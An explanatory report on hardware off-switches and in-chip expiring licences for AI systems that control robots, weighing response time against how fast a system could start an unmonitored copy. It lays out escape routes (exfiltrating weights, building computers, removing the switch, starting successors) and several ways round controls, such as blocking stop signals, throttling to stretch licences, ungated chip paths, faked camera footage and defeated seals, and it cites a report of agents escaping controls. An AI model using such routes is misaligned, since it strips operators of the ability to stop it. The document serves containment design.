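# Hardware off-switches for AI systems that can act in the physical world, and the problem of unmonitored copies

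## What is being proposed, and what would it have to achieve?

A hardware off-switch stops an AI system by acting on the machines that run it, for example by cutting their power or disabling their chips, so it does not rely on the software to shut itself down. Research on such switches is part of AI containment, the branch of AI safety that studies ways to limit what a system can do while its designers are unsure how it will behave.

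One form of containment gives the system a great deal of freedom and relies almost entirely on the switch for safety. The system may use general-purpose actuators. Actuators are the devices through which a system acts on the physical world, such as motors, robot arms and vehicles, and general-purpose ones can do a wide range of physical work, including building and repairing other machines. The operators, who are responsible for the system and watch it, keep a remote shutoff. The system may be able to break the shutoff, but not without leaving evidence that the operators can detect.

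The obvious weak point of an off-switch is that the system might be copied. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A system that can build machines might therefore start an unmonitored copy, meaning a copy or successor that the operators' shutoff does not reach. The switch would then stop only the original. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), interest in the problem has grown since July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that led OpenAI to overhaul its emergency procedures.

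### What the actuators buy

The older approach to containment restricts the system's output. In a very strict version, the system only answers a small number of multiple-choice questions. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, considered this effective at preventing a system from persuading people to release it, but wrote that it "would severely hamper" the system's usefulness. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human ability at most intellectual tasks.) They sorted containment measures by how much they burden the work. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones involve noticeable compromises, and heavy ones severely hinder the work. Their example of a measure with almost no burden was an off button within easy reach.

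A remote switch with tamper evidence costs more than a button on the wall, since it needs special hardware and people to inspect it. It probably counts as medium containment, the class in which *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) puts specialised hardware and real-time outside supervision. It is still a much smaller burden than limiting the AI system to text.

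In exchange, the operators get physical work. A system confined to text can design a pump, but people have to make it. In a 1972 lecture quoted at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an extreme case, in which self-reproducing machines could build cities, put up power stations, launch spacecraft or raise chickens. He thought they could relieve "all the purely economic difficulties of mankind". He also assumed that the programs would always remain under human control, which the off-switch is meant to ensure.

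Confinement to text is also less safe than it looks. Babcock and colleagues cite an informal experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let him out, even though they stood to lose money by doing so. Others have repeated the result. Still, a system limited to text has to act through people, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. Actuators remove that obstacle, because a system with robot arms can unscrew a panel by itself.

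Another way to allow physical work is to check every command before it reaches the motors. *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) describes a prototype that borrows from the inspection of nuclear weapons. The language model that steers the robot sends its commands through a one-way link to a separate checker, which never sees the user's request and only tests whether the commands obey the rules. If the checker is uncertain, it can first order a physical measurement. A demonstration with a Spot robot used an aluminium cube, a uranium cube, a scale and a Geiger counter. The checker blocks any command that it finds unsafe or cannot verify. The box is mainly meant to stop a human user with bad intentions, though it could also guard against a misbehaving model. Its drawback is that the checker has to understand each command well enough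 to judge it, whereas the operators of an off-switch only have to recognise in time that something has gone wrong.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Engineers distinguish several kinds of protection against interference with hardware. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it. The simplest example is a numbered seal across a cabinet door, which anyone can cut and which reveals the interference only when an inspector looks. Tamper-resistant hardware, such as a welded steel housing, is difficult to interfere with. It delays an intruder but raises no alarm. Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and immediately responds on its own, for example by erasing the cryptographic keys that the system needs to run.

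A secure enclosure, a sealed housing around the chips, can combine all of these. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses enclosures for accelerators, the chips specialised for running or training AI models. One of its ideas is to broadcast radio waves inside the housing and measure their reflections, since a hole in the wall would change the pattern. Accelerators draw hundreds of watts, so the housing must also release heat without giving anyone a way to reach the chips.

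Strictly, the proposal requires only tamper evidence, meaning that the operators must find out if the system breaks the switch. But this evidence is of little use if they check it after the system has done what it broke the switch to do. Tamper resistance helps by lengthening the time between the first tampering and a working bypass, and an automatic response helps by removing the wait for a human. How much of either a design needs depends on how quickly the system could act once the switch no longer worked.

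### The central condition

The shutoff protects the operators only if it takes effect before an unmonitored copy is running. Response time is the time from the start of the interference or copying until the shutoff has taken effect. Copying time is the time the system needs, from the same starting point, to get an unmonitored copy running. Response time must be shorter than copying time:

$$T_{\text{response}} < T_{\text{copy}}$$

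Response time is itself a sum. Someone or something has to notice a sign of trouble, the operators have to decide what to do, and the shutoff has to take hold:

$$T_{\text{response}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}$$

Better switches mainly shorten the last term. If something blocks a stop signal, the system keeps running. With an expiring permission, the system stops unless it keeps receiving valid approval, so blocking communication does not keep it running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chip licences that apply the same principle and would be enforced inside the accelerator itself. An expiring permission does not shorten the first term, because operators who have noticed nothing will go on renewing it. If they never notice, response time is infinite, and the condition fails however slowly the system copies itself.

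The condition has to hold in the worst case, not just on average. If operators usually react in ten minutes but take two days over a holiday, the relevant response time is two days, because the system can choose when to start. The shutoff also has to stop any work the system has already handed to another machine, which could otherwise go on assembling or downloading even if the original is stopped in time.

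*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in effect claims that the inequality fails by default. It argues that a smarter-than-human system would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until the operators could no longer respond. By the time they noticed an escape attempt, its code could be running elsewhere, perhaps as smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers. Concealment would lengthen response time and smaller copies would shorten copying time, so both would make the inequality harder to satisfy. However, the argument is about systems in corporate datacentres, and whether it applies to a sealed machine with a purpose-built switch depends on how large the two effects are.

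A long record of good behaviour does not guarantee that an AI system will keep behaving well. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody can derive general guarantees about an algorithm by watching what it does without understanding how it works inside.

The system could get an unmonitored copy running by four routes:

- It could use computers that already exist. The system sends its weights to machines outside the operators' control and starts up there. Babcock and colleagues mention copies on internet-connected computers in their 2017 guidelines, and also dormant copies in the firmware of devices, the low-level software that starts a machine.
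- It could build new computers. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, a design for isolating dangerous AI models, want inspectors to verify that no new hardware has appeared beside the old. They had in mind a system that tricks technicians into installing it. A system with general-purpose actuators could do without the technicians.
- It could remove the switch from the original. Here no data has to move at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies this case as a simple game in which a human can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable it. Once the switch is gone, the original itself counts as an unmonitored copy.
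- It could start a different successor, meaning another AI system that pursues the same ends. The successor need not share any weights with the original, so a search for stolen weights would miss it. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a relevant rule for confining programs, transitivity: confinement must extend to any unreliable program that the confined one calls. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, warns that containment becomes difficult once a system can create others, whether as programs or as robots.

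Actuators matter most for building computers and removing the switch, since both are manual jobs. A system can send its weights over a network without them. Operators therefore have to stop the system in time on each route separately, because even excellent seals on the cabinet don't prevent it from sending its weights over the network.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea has no single founding text. Its elements appear in nanotechnology, computer security and AI safety, and only recent designs combine most of them.

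Several ingredients of these proposals were probably first stated clearly in a set of guidelines for molecular manufacturing from 1999–2000, which the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, sponsored and which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft. To prevent machines from multiplying out of control, the guidelines recommended making them dependent on broadcast transmissions or on an artificial "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. They also recommended termination dates in the devices and an audit trail for replication. Dependence on a broadcast is very close to an expiring permission, and an audit trail gives people something to inspect. But these safeguards were meant for machines that might malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, and it is harder to control a machine that looks for a way around its own safeguards.

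Babcock and colleagues focused on that harder problem in 2016. They argued that powering down the hardware, an option people often find reassuring, may not always be enough, because a system that understands its situation can find ways around it. They summed up containment as the problem of making the power-down work. Their example is a system trained to get high scores at *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run arbitrary code and set the score to $2^{31}-1$, the largest number that fits in its score field. Seeking only a higher score, a capable system might do the same, then find that the surrounding software can register a still higher number, break out of the game console's emulator to reach it, and end up running code on a server.

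They derived six requirements for a container from such cases. It should block unintended channels in and out, protect the logs from alteration, and support tripwires, which are checks that halt the system when something looks wrong. It should also make runs reproducible, allow developers to reset the hardware to a pristine state, and keep parallel tests from communicating. No available software met all six. They proposed overlapping layers of defence with intrusion detection, so that developers could shut the system down before it used a breach in one layer to get through the next. This applies the central condition to software. However, their container was for testing, while a switch on working machinery would have to remain effective for as long as the machinery runs. They said explicitly in the 2017 guidelines that containment is not a long-term solution.

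Turchin took the layers from nuclear engineering. In a nuclear plant, the reactor's design limits the chain reaction, and emergency rods stop it if detectors register too many neutrons. Further systems take over if the reactor is damaged, and a concrete building and an exclusion zone limit the harm from whatever gets out. The counterparts for AI are a design that fails safely, circuit breakers that trip when the system turns against its owners, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort measures against a system that has already escaped. Turchin's list of ways to turn an AI off includes a remotely controlled power plug and an automatic shutdown unless humans give confirmation every hour.

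If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail one time in 10,000. Turchin concedes that this multiplication may mislead, because an agent powerful enough to get through one layer may get through them all. He concludes that confinement will eventually fail, so people should use a powerful system only a limited number of times. If each use has a one-in-10,000 chance of a tragic error, the chance of no such error in a thousand uses is about 90 per cent. Limiting use suits a system that answers occasional questions much better than one that runs machines around the clock.

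The most detailed early hardware design appeared on the forum LessWrong, in reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a post that challenged readers to write down principles for a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct or stop it. The reply mostly described the system's housing rather than its inner principles. Separate, simpler electronics control the power. Anyone on site can cut it with one of several physical switches, and remote breakers cut it by firing small explosive charges, so nobody can undo the cut from a distance. After any unexpected reset, the power stays off until a person restores it by hand. The system cannot write to permanent memory, so it loses everything it has learned when the power goes off, and it cannot read its own code. Watchdog circuits cut the power even if a sensor merely stops reporting.

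That design differs from the proposal here in two ways. Its author assumed that general intelligence might run only on rare, specialised hardware, in which case a system could not copy itself onto existing computers. That assumption looks weak now that companies run large models on accelerators they can buy. The author also would not have given the system control of actuators. If it offers plans for a factory that it would control remotely, the author recommends declining, asking for the drawings and building the product by conventional means.

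In the academic literature, *Guillotine*, by Mickens and colleagues, comes closest to the full arrangement. Every output, including commands to physical actuators, passes through a supervised channel. The hardware is tamper-resistant and tamper-evident, and the system goes offline if regular signals between it and the control console stop. The kill switches range from unplugging the cables to flooding or burning the datacentre. The paper calls for periodic human inspection but does not specify the interval, which determines whether the operators arrive in time.

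### The robot workshop

In a hypothetical example, an AI system runs a robot workshop whose arms and machine tools can make and repair most kinds of machine. Its accelerators and 1 terabyte of weights sit in one sealed cabinet. The system works under an expiring permission that the operators renew every hour, and an inspector examines the seals once a day.

The numbers are round but not arbitrary. Turchin estimates file size at one byte per parameter (a single number among the weights), so a terabyte holds a trillion parameters. Mickens and colleagues mention a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-4 has more than that. Hourly renewal matches the interval in Turchin's list. The single cabinet is the least realistic part, since the strongest systems run across many computers and, as Axios notes, can't be shut off by pulling a single plug. This simplification mostly favours the operators, because one cabinet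 is easier to seal and watch than a datacentre, though a larger system would also have more weights to carry away.

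## How can an AI system and its machines be shut off from a distance?

If an AI system can cut cables, whether its off-switch relies on a stop signal or an expiring permission matters more than how fast the switch works.

### Stop signals and expiring permissions

Most of the switches that AI companies use today are stop signals. Axios reports that a monitoring system at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and that they pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Both systems need a working connection to the computers or services involved.

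A stop signal will not arrive if a metal housing blocks radio waves or the cable is cut. Because the signal normally goes unused, the operators may not discover the problem until they need the switch. Petrie chooses a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place. In the workshop, the robot arms could unplug the data cable and wrap the cabinet in foil within minutes. This would block a stop signal, but if the system ran on an expiring permission, it would also block the next approval. Each renewal also tests the channel, so a fault shows up within one licence period.

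The operators could get a similar effect without special chips by fitting the power supply with a relay that stays closed only while it receives a voltage from the control room. Cutting the control wire would then cut the power. But a system with arms can run a cable around the relay or connect a battery. The check therefore has to be somewhere the arms can't easily reach, and the obvious place is inside the chip. To keep running, the system then has to forge an approval, reuse an old one, alter the counter or bypass the checking circuit.

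### Licences enforced inside the chip

Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of the chip's ordinary logic, for example a circuit that adds numbers or a junction that routes data left or right. The blocks work independently of each other, and each goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its piece of logic does nothing. The block generates a 128-bit random number from the irregular timing of a small ring of logic gates.
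2. The chip collects the random numbers from its blocks and sends them to whoever authorises its use, in this case the operators.
3. The operators sign each number with a private cryptographic key. The result is a licence for that block and that number only.
4. The block verifies the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit, and checks that the licence matches its current number.
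5. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts its piece of logic, and the chip's computations go wrong.

The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. Petrie puts the chance that a new number repeats an earlier one at about $10^{-25}$ after 36 trillion licences. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly that many in five years if each block needed two a day. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so someone who scans the chip finds nothing that would let them forge a licence. The wiring that carries numbers and licences around the chip also needs little protection, because an altered licence fails the check.

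Most of a block consists of the circuit that verifies signatures. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie's figure for the whole block is under 40,000. An Nvidia H100, a common AI accelerator, has 80 billion transistors. The share taken by 10,000 blocks is therefore at most about

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

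which agrees with Petrie's estimate of the chip area.

The large number of blocks is the main defence against physical attack, because attackers have to disable most of them without damaging the adjacent logic. A laser pulse or a voltage spike might make one block skip its check, but it is unlikely to affect thousands at once. A focused ion beam can edit circuits, but most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve features as small as those on the newest chips.

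Petrie's threat model is a secret project with around a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips without anyone noticing. A more ambitious version adds a state that attacks the chips openly. The AI system in the workshop needs far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights fits on thirteen of them. Disabling more than half of the 10,000 blocks on each chip would still take over 65,000 precise edits. At one edit a minute, day and night, this would take about six weeks, and the operators would have to keep issuing licences throughout. The design therefore probably protects even a small set of chips from slow physical work, provided that somebody notices the work.

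This design is weaker against a shortcut that disables many blocks in the same way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges the budget of 40,000 transistors tight once designers add the usual defences against voltage glitches and against attackers who read a circuit's power use. The blocks are also spread across the chip with no hardened boundary around them. A secure enclosure would provide one, but attackers would then have only a single barrier to breach. Software could also avoid the blocks, without any tools, by using only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout so that several blocks gate every path. An AI system that writes its own low-level chip code would be well placed to find any path the auditors missed.

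Anyone who stole the private key could sign unlimited licences, which would defeat all the blocks at once. Protecting the keys is therefore as important as the circuit.

A subtler weakness is that the allowance counts operations rather than time. An allowance that covers an hour at full speed lasts ten hours at a tenth of the speed, and some steps in making a copy, such as sending a file, need very little computation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version that would run in the chip's firmware and count clock cycles, which track elapsed time more closely. Its sample licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, or about eight days at the 1,410 megahertz of an Nvidia A100, but slowing the clock would stretch that allowance too. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, uses signed licences that carry both a budget and an expiry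 date, which the chip enforces without network contact. The expiry date prevents a system from extending its licence by running slowly, if the chip has a clock that the system can't set back.

The random numbers have to leave the chip, which might worry people who run isolated datacentres, because other data could be hidden among them. This is a problem for small secrets but hardly for weights, because the output is so small. Petrie mentions about 10 kilobytes, but that is only enough for roughly a thousand blocks. With 10,000 blocks and 16 bytes per number, each chip would send 160 kilobytes per renewal. Thirteen chips renewing hourly would send about 2 megabytes an hour, and at that rate a terabyte of hidden weights would take around 55 years to get out.

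No manufacturer makes such a chip yet. Ansari classes hardware off-switches among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. The Future of Life Institute has built a related proof of concept, in which a model runs inside Intel's secure hardware with an off-switch that its user can't remove. It used ordinary processors and was too slow for practical use. The firmware version could arrive sooner. Petrie guessed in 2024 that a robust version would take six months to write, and that the H100 probably had the necessary security features. However, this version puts all the checking in one place, so a single successful physical attack is enough to defeat it.

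Chipmakers would also have to cooperate, and NVIDIA has publicly rejected kill switches in its products, saying they "create single points of failure". Petrie's blocks reasonably address that objection for the chip itself, but not for the signing keys, whose loss would permanently disable every chip that depends on them.

### A stop signal inside the chip

In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton senior thesis, Forzani (2026) takes the other approach and builds a stop mechanism into the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte encrypted message. A small circuit monitors the data that the GPU writes to memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the model. When the circuit detects the message, it verifies the message with a secret key stored on the chip and checks a counter, so that replaying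 an old message doesn't work. It then disables the GPU or slows it down.

Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware description language, which engineers use to specify and test a chip before it is manufactured, and verified it on two designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In both, the circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched as intended. It adds less than one part per million to the area of a GPU, so Petrie's 10,000 blocks take up more than 5,000 times as much space. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about a microsecond at an A100's clock speed.

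The message still has to reach the circuit, and the model might be looking for it, so Forzani hid it in ordinary-looking sentences. A language model converts the meanings of these sentences into lists of numbers, which encode the message's bytes. However, the sentences are odd enough for a statistical test to detect, and the computation that decodes them looks different from the model's normal work. A system that spotted either sign could try to block the message before it reached the circuit. Forzani's design also differs from Petrie's main design in using a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key from the chip could write valid messages.

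A remote signal can also slow an AI system instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 chip whose memory system could be slowed on command. Cutting one part of the on-chip cache to an eighth reduced how fast a model reads its input by 80 per cent, but had almost no effect on how fast it writes its output. Adding delay to the same cache slowed writing by 80 per cent and barely affected reading, so a switch that slows both needs both mechanisms. The slower mechanism settles after about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently an error in the units.

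Slowing the system is useful while people are still deciding what to do. If an alarm immediately cut the workshop's accelerators to a fifth of their speed, the system could do only six minutes' worth of normal computation during a 30-minute investigation. A false alarm would also disrupt less work than it would if it triggered a full stop, so the operators could use a more sensitive alarm. But Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip, which is a strong assumption when the system has machine tools. The slowdown also affects only what runs on the accelerators.

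The two kinds of switch complement each other. A stop signal takes effect almost at once if it arrives, while a licence shuts the system off only when it expires, which may be most of its term away. But an escaping system would presumably block the signal first, so the operators should plan for the worst case as if they had only the licence.

### How long should a licence last?

Suppose each licence lasts for a time $L$, and the operators issue the next one just as the last runs out. If they decide to refuse renewal at a random moment, $x$ minutes after the last one, the system runs on for another $L - x$. On average it runs on for

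$$\frac{1}{L}\int_0^L (L-x)\,dx = \frac{L}{2}$$

and in the worst case, when the decision comes just after a renewal, for the whole of $L$. In the workshop, where a licence lasts an hour, that means 30 minutes on average and 60 at worst. If the system can predict how long the operators usually take to decide, it can time its start so that the decision comes just after a renewal.

This delay comes on top of the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which gives responders 30 minutes, the workshop could run for up to 90 minutes after an alarm.

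Shorter licences help, and they look practical for a single site. Hourly renewal would take 130,000 signatures an hour, or about 36 a second, which an ordinary server can produce. But Petrie advises licences that last for days, so that people have time to repair a broken connection before legitimate work stops.

| Licence length | Average time until the stop | Worst case | Licences per block in five years |
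|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | about 2.6 million |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 43,800 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 1,825 |
| 3 days | 36 hours | 3 days | about 610 |

Renewing licences early does not remove the conflict. Suppose the operators renew every hour, but each licence lasts three days. The system always has at least 71 hours left, so it can survive an outage of that length, but it also runs for another 71 to 72 hours after the operators refuse to renew. More generally, if licences last $L$ and are renewed every $r$, the system can survive an outage of $L - r$, and it runs for at least $L - r$ after a refusal. Any extra protection against network failure therefore lets a dangerous system run longer by the same amount. Unused licences have the same effect. Petrie warned in 2024 that chip owners could stockpile them, and noted that regulators might demand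 proof that old licences had been used up before issuing more.

Petrie's backup designs also limit how often licences can be renewed. To guard against a flaw in the random numbers or the cryptography, some blocks would use permanent memory that the chip can write only once. One variant uses up a bit for every licence. Petrie allots it 2,000 bits, which is enough for daily licences over five years, but hourly licences would need 43,800. Another variant uses no cryptography and reveals 50 bits of a stored secret with every licence, so Petrie suggests monthly licences. The workshop could use hourly licences for most blocks and monthly ones for the rest. An attacker who broke the cryptography could then keep the chip running for up to a month before the blocks with monthly licences halted it.

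The conflict is milder for the workshop than for the chips Petrie had in mind, which might be anywhere in the world. The workshop's operators can be in the next building, connected by two separate cables, and someone can carry licences over on a storage device if both fail. Expiry also need not stop a chip completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses a licensing scheme in which a chip without a licence may continue at reduced capacity, and Ansari reports a version in which it drops to 1 per cent. At that rate, an hour of running yields 36 seconds' worth of work at full capacity. That is little for a system that still has to plan its escape, but it may be enough for one that only needs to keep a file transfer going.

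Rocket engineers face much the same choice when they lose contact with a rocket that they may have to destroy. CustomsMobile's *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses* reproduces an older US launch rule under which they had to calculate the shortest time in which a rocket under thrust could go from normal flight to endangering people. That time then determined what the safety crew did when the tracking data stopped. The equivalent here is to start from the shortest plausible copying time and subtract the other delays:

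$$L < T_{\text{copy}} - t_{\text{notice}} - t_{\text{decide}}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, no licence is short enough. If it is positive but only a few minutes, the operators have to accept that network faults will sometimes stop legitimate work, which can be expensive. In 2017, a safety officer ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron four minutes after launch because contact had been lost, O'Callaghan reports in the magazine *Aerospace America*. A programming error in equipment on the ground had caused the loss of contact.

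### Bringing the machines to a safe stop

Accelerators without a licence do no useful computation, but much of the workshop doesn't run on accelerators. The cabinet also contains ordinary processors, disks and network equipment, and an ordinary processor can go on sending a file after every accelerator has halted. Each robot arm and machine tool has its own controller, a small computer that turns instructions into movement. A milling machine that receives a twelve-hour job at noon can keep cutting until midnight even if the system that sent the job is shut off, so it could still finish a part for a new computer.

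*Guillotine*, by Mickens and colleagues, addresses some of this with several levels of isolation. At the "severed" level, the model loses every channel to the outside, including its actuators, but its processors stay on so that investigators can examine the memory. At the "offline" level, the processors lose power and the network and power cables disconnect. Severing the model would stop new commands to the workshop's machines, but commands already stored in their controllers would remain there.

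Industrial safety rules deal with a similar problem. The EU Machinery Regulation requires that, when machines work together, the stop controls can halt all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. US launch rules similarly required a termination system to disable every rocket stage that could reach a populated area. For the workshop, the simplest way to comply is probably to give every controller its own expiring permission, issued by the operators, not the AI system. When the permission expires, the controller must stop its machine.

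How it does so matters, because a machine without power isn't necessarily a safe one. A flywheel keeps spinning, a compressed-air tank stays under pressure, and a raised load can fall. Engineers use three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
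- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is often not the safest option. The machine keeps moving until friction overcomes its inertia, as Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* explains. For example, a carriage moving at 2 metres a second on a track with a friction coefficient of 0.1 coasts for about 2 metres without power. If its motors brake it at 4 metres per second squared, it stops in half a metre. NFPA 79, the US standard for industrial machinery, required category 0 for emergency stops until 2002, when it began to also allow category 1, which brakes the machine before cutting power.

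During a category 1 stop, the controller needs power and working software. This is a drawback that an ordinary factory doesn't have, because the AI system may have written the software. A separate timer should therefore cut the power after a few seconds, whether or not the controller reports that the machine is at rest. Category 2 is unsuitable as a final state because a machine with power can start moving again.

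The European rules also list what must not happen when the power goes. A failure of the power supply or the network must not create a hazard, and no moving part, or anything the machine is holding, may fall or fly off. An arm that lifts steel with an electromagnet would break this rule under category 0, so it needs a grip that holds without power. The rules allow some circuits to stay connected to hold parts, but in the workshop each of those circuits would be a power source that the shutoff doesn't reach. Brakes that springs apply when the power fails would be a better choice.

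Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Under the European rules, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. Petrie's blocks also prevent an automatic restart, because their allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If an AI system had arranged for a stored program to reconnect the mains, its accelerators would still need a new licence to run.

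Industrial emergency stops have a clear limit as a model for AI off-switches, because factory engineers don't normally have to worry that a robot will rewire its own stop circuit. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that reduces harm after other protection has failed. It is meant to protect people from machines that malfunction or from their own mistakes.

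### What rocket launches add

A rocket's flight termination system has to work from a distance and within seconds. Typically it is a set of explosive charges that tear open the tanks, so that the fuel burns in the air and the rocket can't reach a town. A NASA official quoted by O'Callaghan says that a human operator takes three to five seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, while an automatic system on board takes milliseconds. An automatic system also keeps working when the rocket is beyond the horizon and out of contact. SpaceX first flew one on a Falcon 9 in 2017.

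SpaceX's Starship carried an automatic self-destruct system on its first full test flight on 20 April 2023. According to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, the rocket lost its steering 85 seconds after launch. It began to tumble, and the system issued the command to destroy it. SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket stayed in one piece.

Accounts differ on how long the delay lasted. Foust, in *Starship after the dust settles*, reports Musk's figure of about 40 seconds from the command until the rocket broke up, and O'Callaghan also gives 40 seconds. Fortune (2023) wrote "nearly a minute". The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), mentioned only "an unexpected delay" in its letter closing the investigation. Forty seconds is the better figure because it comes from the company that had the flight data.

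Musk said the explosive cord was too short to rupture the tanks quickly, and thought that the thicker air lower down probably helped to break the rocket apart. The decision and the command had both worked, and almost all of the delay came from the last step, physically breaking up the rocket. The FAA listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. The workshop's operators would need equivalent testing. They could refuse a licence without warning on an ordinary working day, with the machines under load, and measure how long it takes for every file transfer to end and every arm to stop.

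## How would the operators know that the switch had been tampered with?

The workshop's licences stop the AI system only if the operators learn that something is wrong, and so far the operators rely on checking the seals once a day. Stronger methods of detecting tampering range from cameras to housings that destroy the keys stored inside them when someone opens them.

### Seals and cameras

Johnston explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) that a seal may be easy to break but is useful because it is hard to repair. Seals include numbered straps, wire loops, and electronic seals that send pulses of light through an optical fibre and register a break if a pulse fails to return.

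Roger Johnston ran a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that tested how well seals work, and later led similar work at Argonne National Laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated if they could open the container and leave behind a seal that passed inspection. Johnston and Garcia studied 94 seals and learned to defeat all of them (*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*). Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco demonstrated 289 attacks on a larger set and again defeated every seal quickly with simple tools (*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, 2002).

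By 2006 the team had closely studied 244 seal designs, 46 of which were in use for nuclear safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A well-practised person working alone took an average of 1.4 minutes to defeat a seal, with a median of 43 seconds, and every design failed within about half an hour. Working out a successful attack took a median of 12 minutes, though becoming good at it often took much longer. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports a correlation of only 0.10 between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it, with each extra dollar adding about 0.3 seconds.

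About 60 per cent of the attacks on seals had simple, cheap countermeasures and another 30 per cent had more complicated ones, which apparently leaves about one in ten without a good countermeasure. Most of the remedies change how people install and check the seals. Few inspectors, for example, carry a genuine seal for comparison, and those checking electronic seals tend to trust the electronic reader even when the seal is visibly damaged. Johnston thought that a modest seal used with great care could work better than a sophisticated one used badly.

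Cameras can detect tampering between inspections. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest combining seals with round-the-clock video, which most datacentres already have. In the workshop, a robot arm reaching for the cabinet would be much easier to spot than a faint mark on a seal. But the cameras need their own cables, out of the arms' reach, and should sign their images cryptographically, since a capable AI system could probably produce convincing footage of an untouched cabinet. A person or a program also has to watch the video, and any such program should be separate from the AI system that the switch controls.

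### How long would tampering stay hidden?

Suppose an inspector comes every $\tau$ hours and each visit detects existing tampering with probability $p$, independently of earlier visits. If the tampering happens at a random moment, the next visit is on average $\tau/2$ hours away. It takes an average of $1/p$ visits to detect the tampering, so on average $1/p - 1$ visits fail, and each failure adds another $\tau$ hours. The expected delay is therefore

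$$\frac{\tau}{2} + \tau\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = \tau\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For the workshop, with daily visits and a 90 per cent chance of detection, this gives

$$24\left(\frac{1}{0.9} - \frac{1}{2}\right) \approx 14.7 \text{ hours}$$

This is far longer than the other delays. The operators' 30 minutes to decide and the average of 30 minutes left on an hourly licence add one hour. Inspecting twice a day would save more than seven of the nearly sixteen hours, while shortening the licence to a minute would save about half an hour.

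Ninety per cent may also be optimistic. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had quickly tampered with, and the experts did no better than chance. Such packaging is cheaper than a good seal, so the result doesn't apply directly. But if the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the expected delay would be 36 hours, and at 10 per cent it would be nine and a half days.

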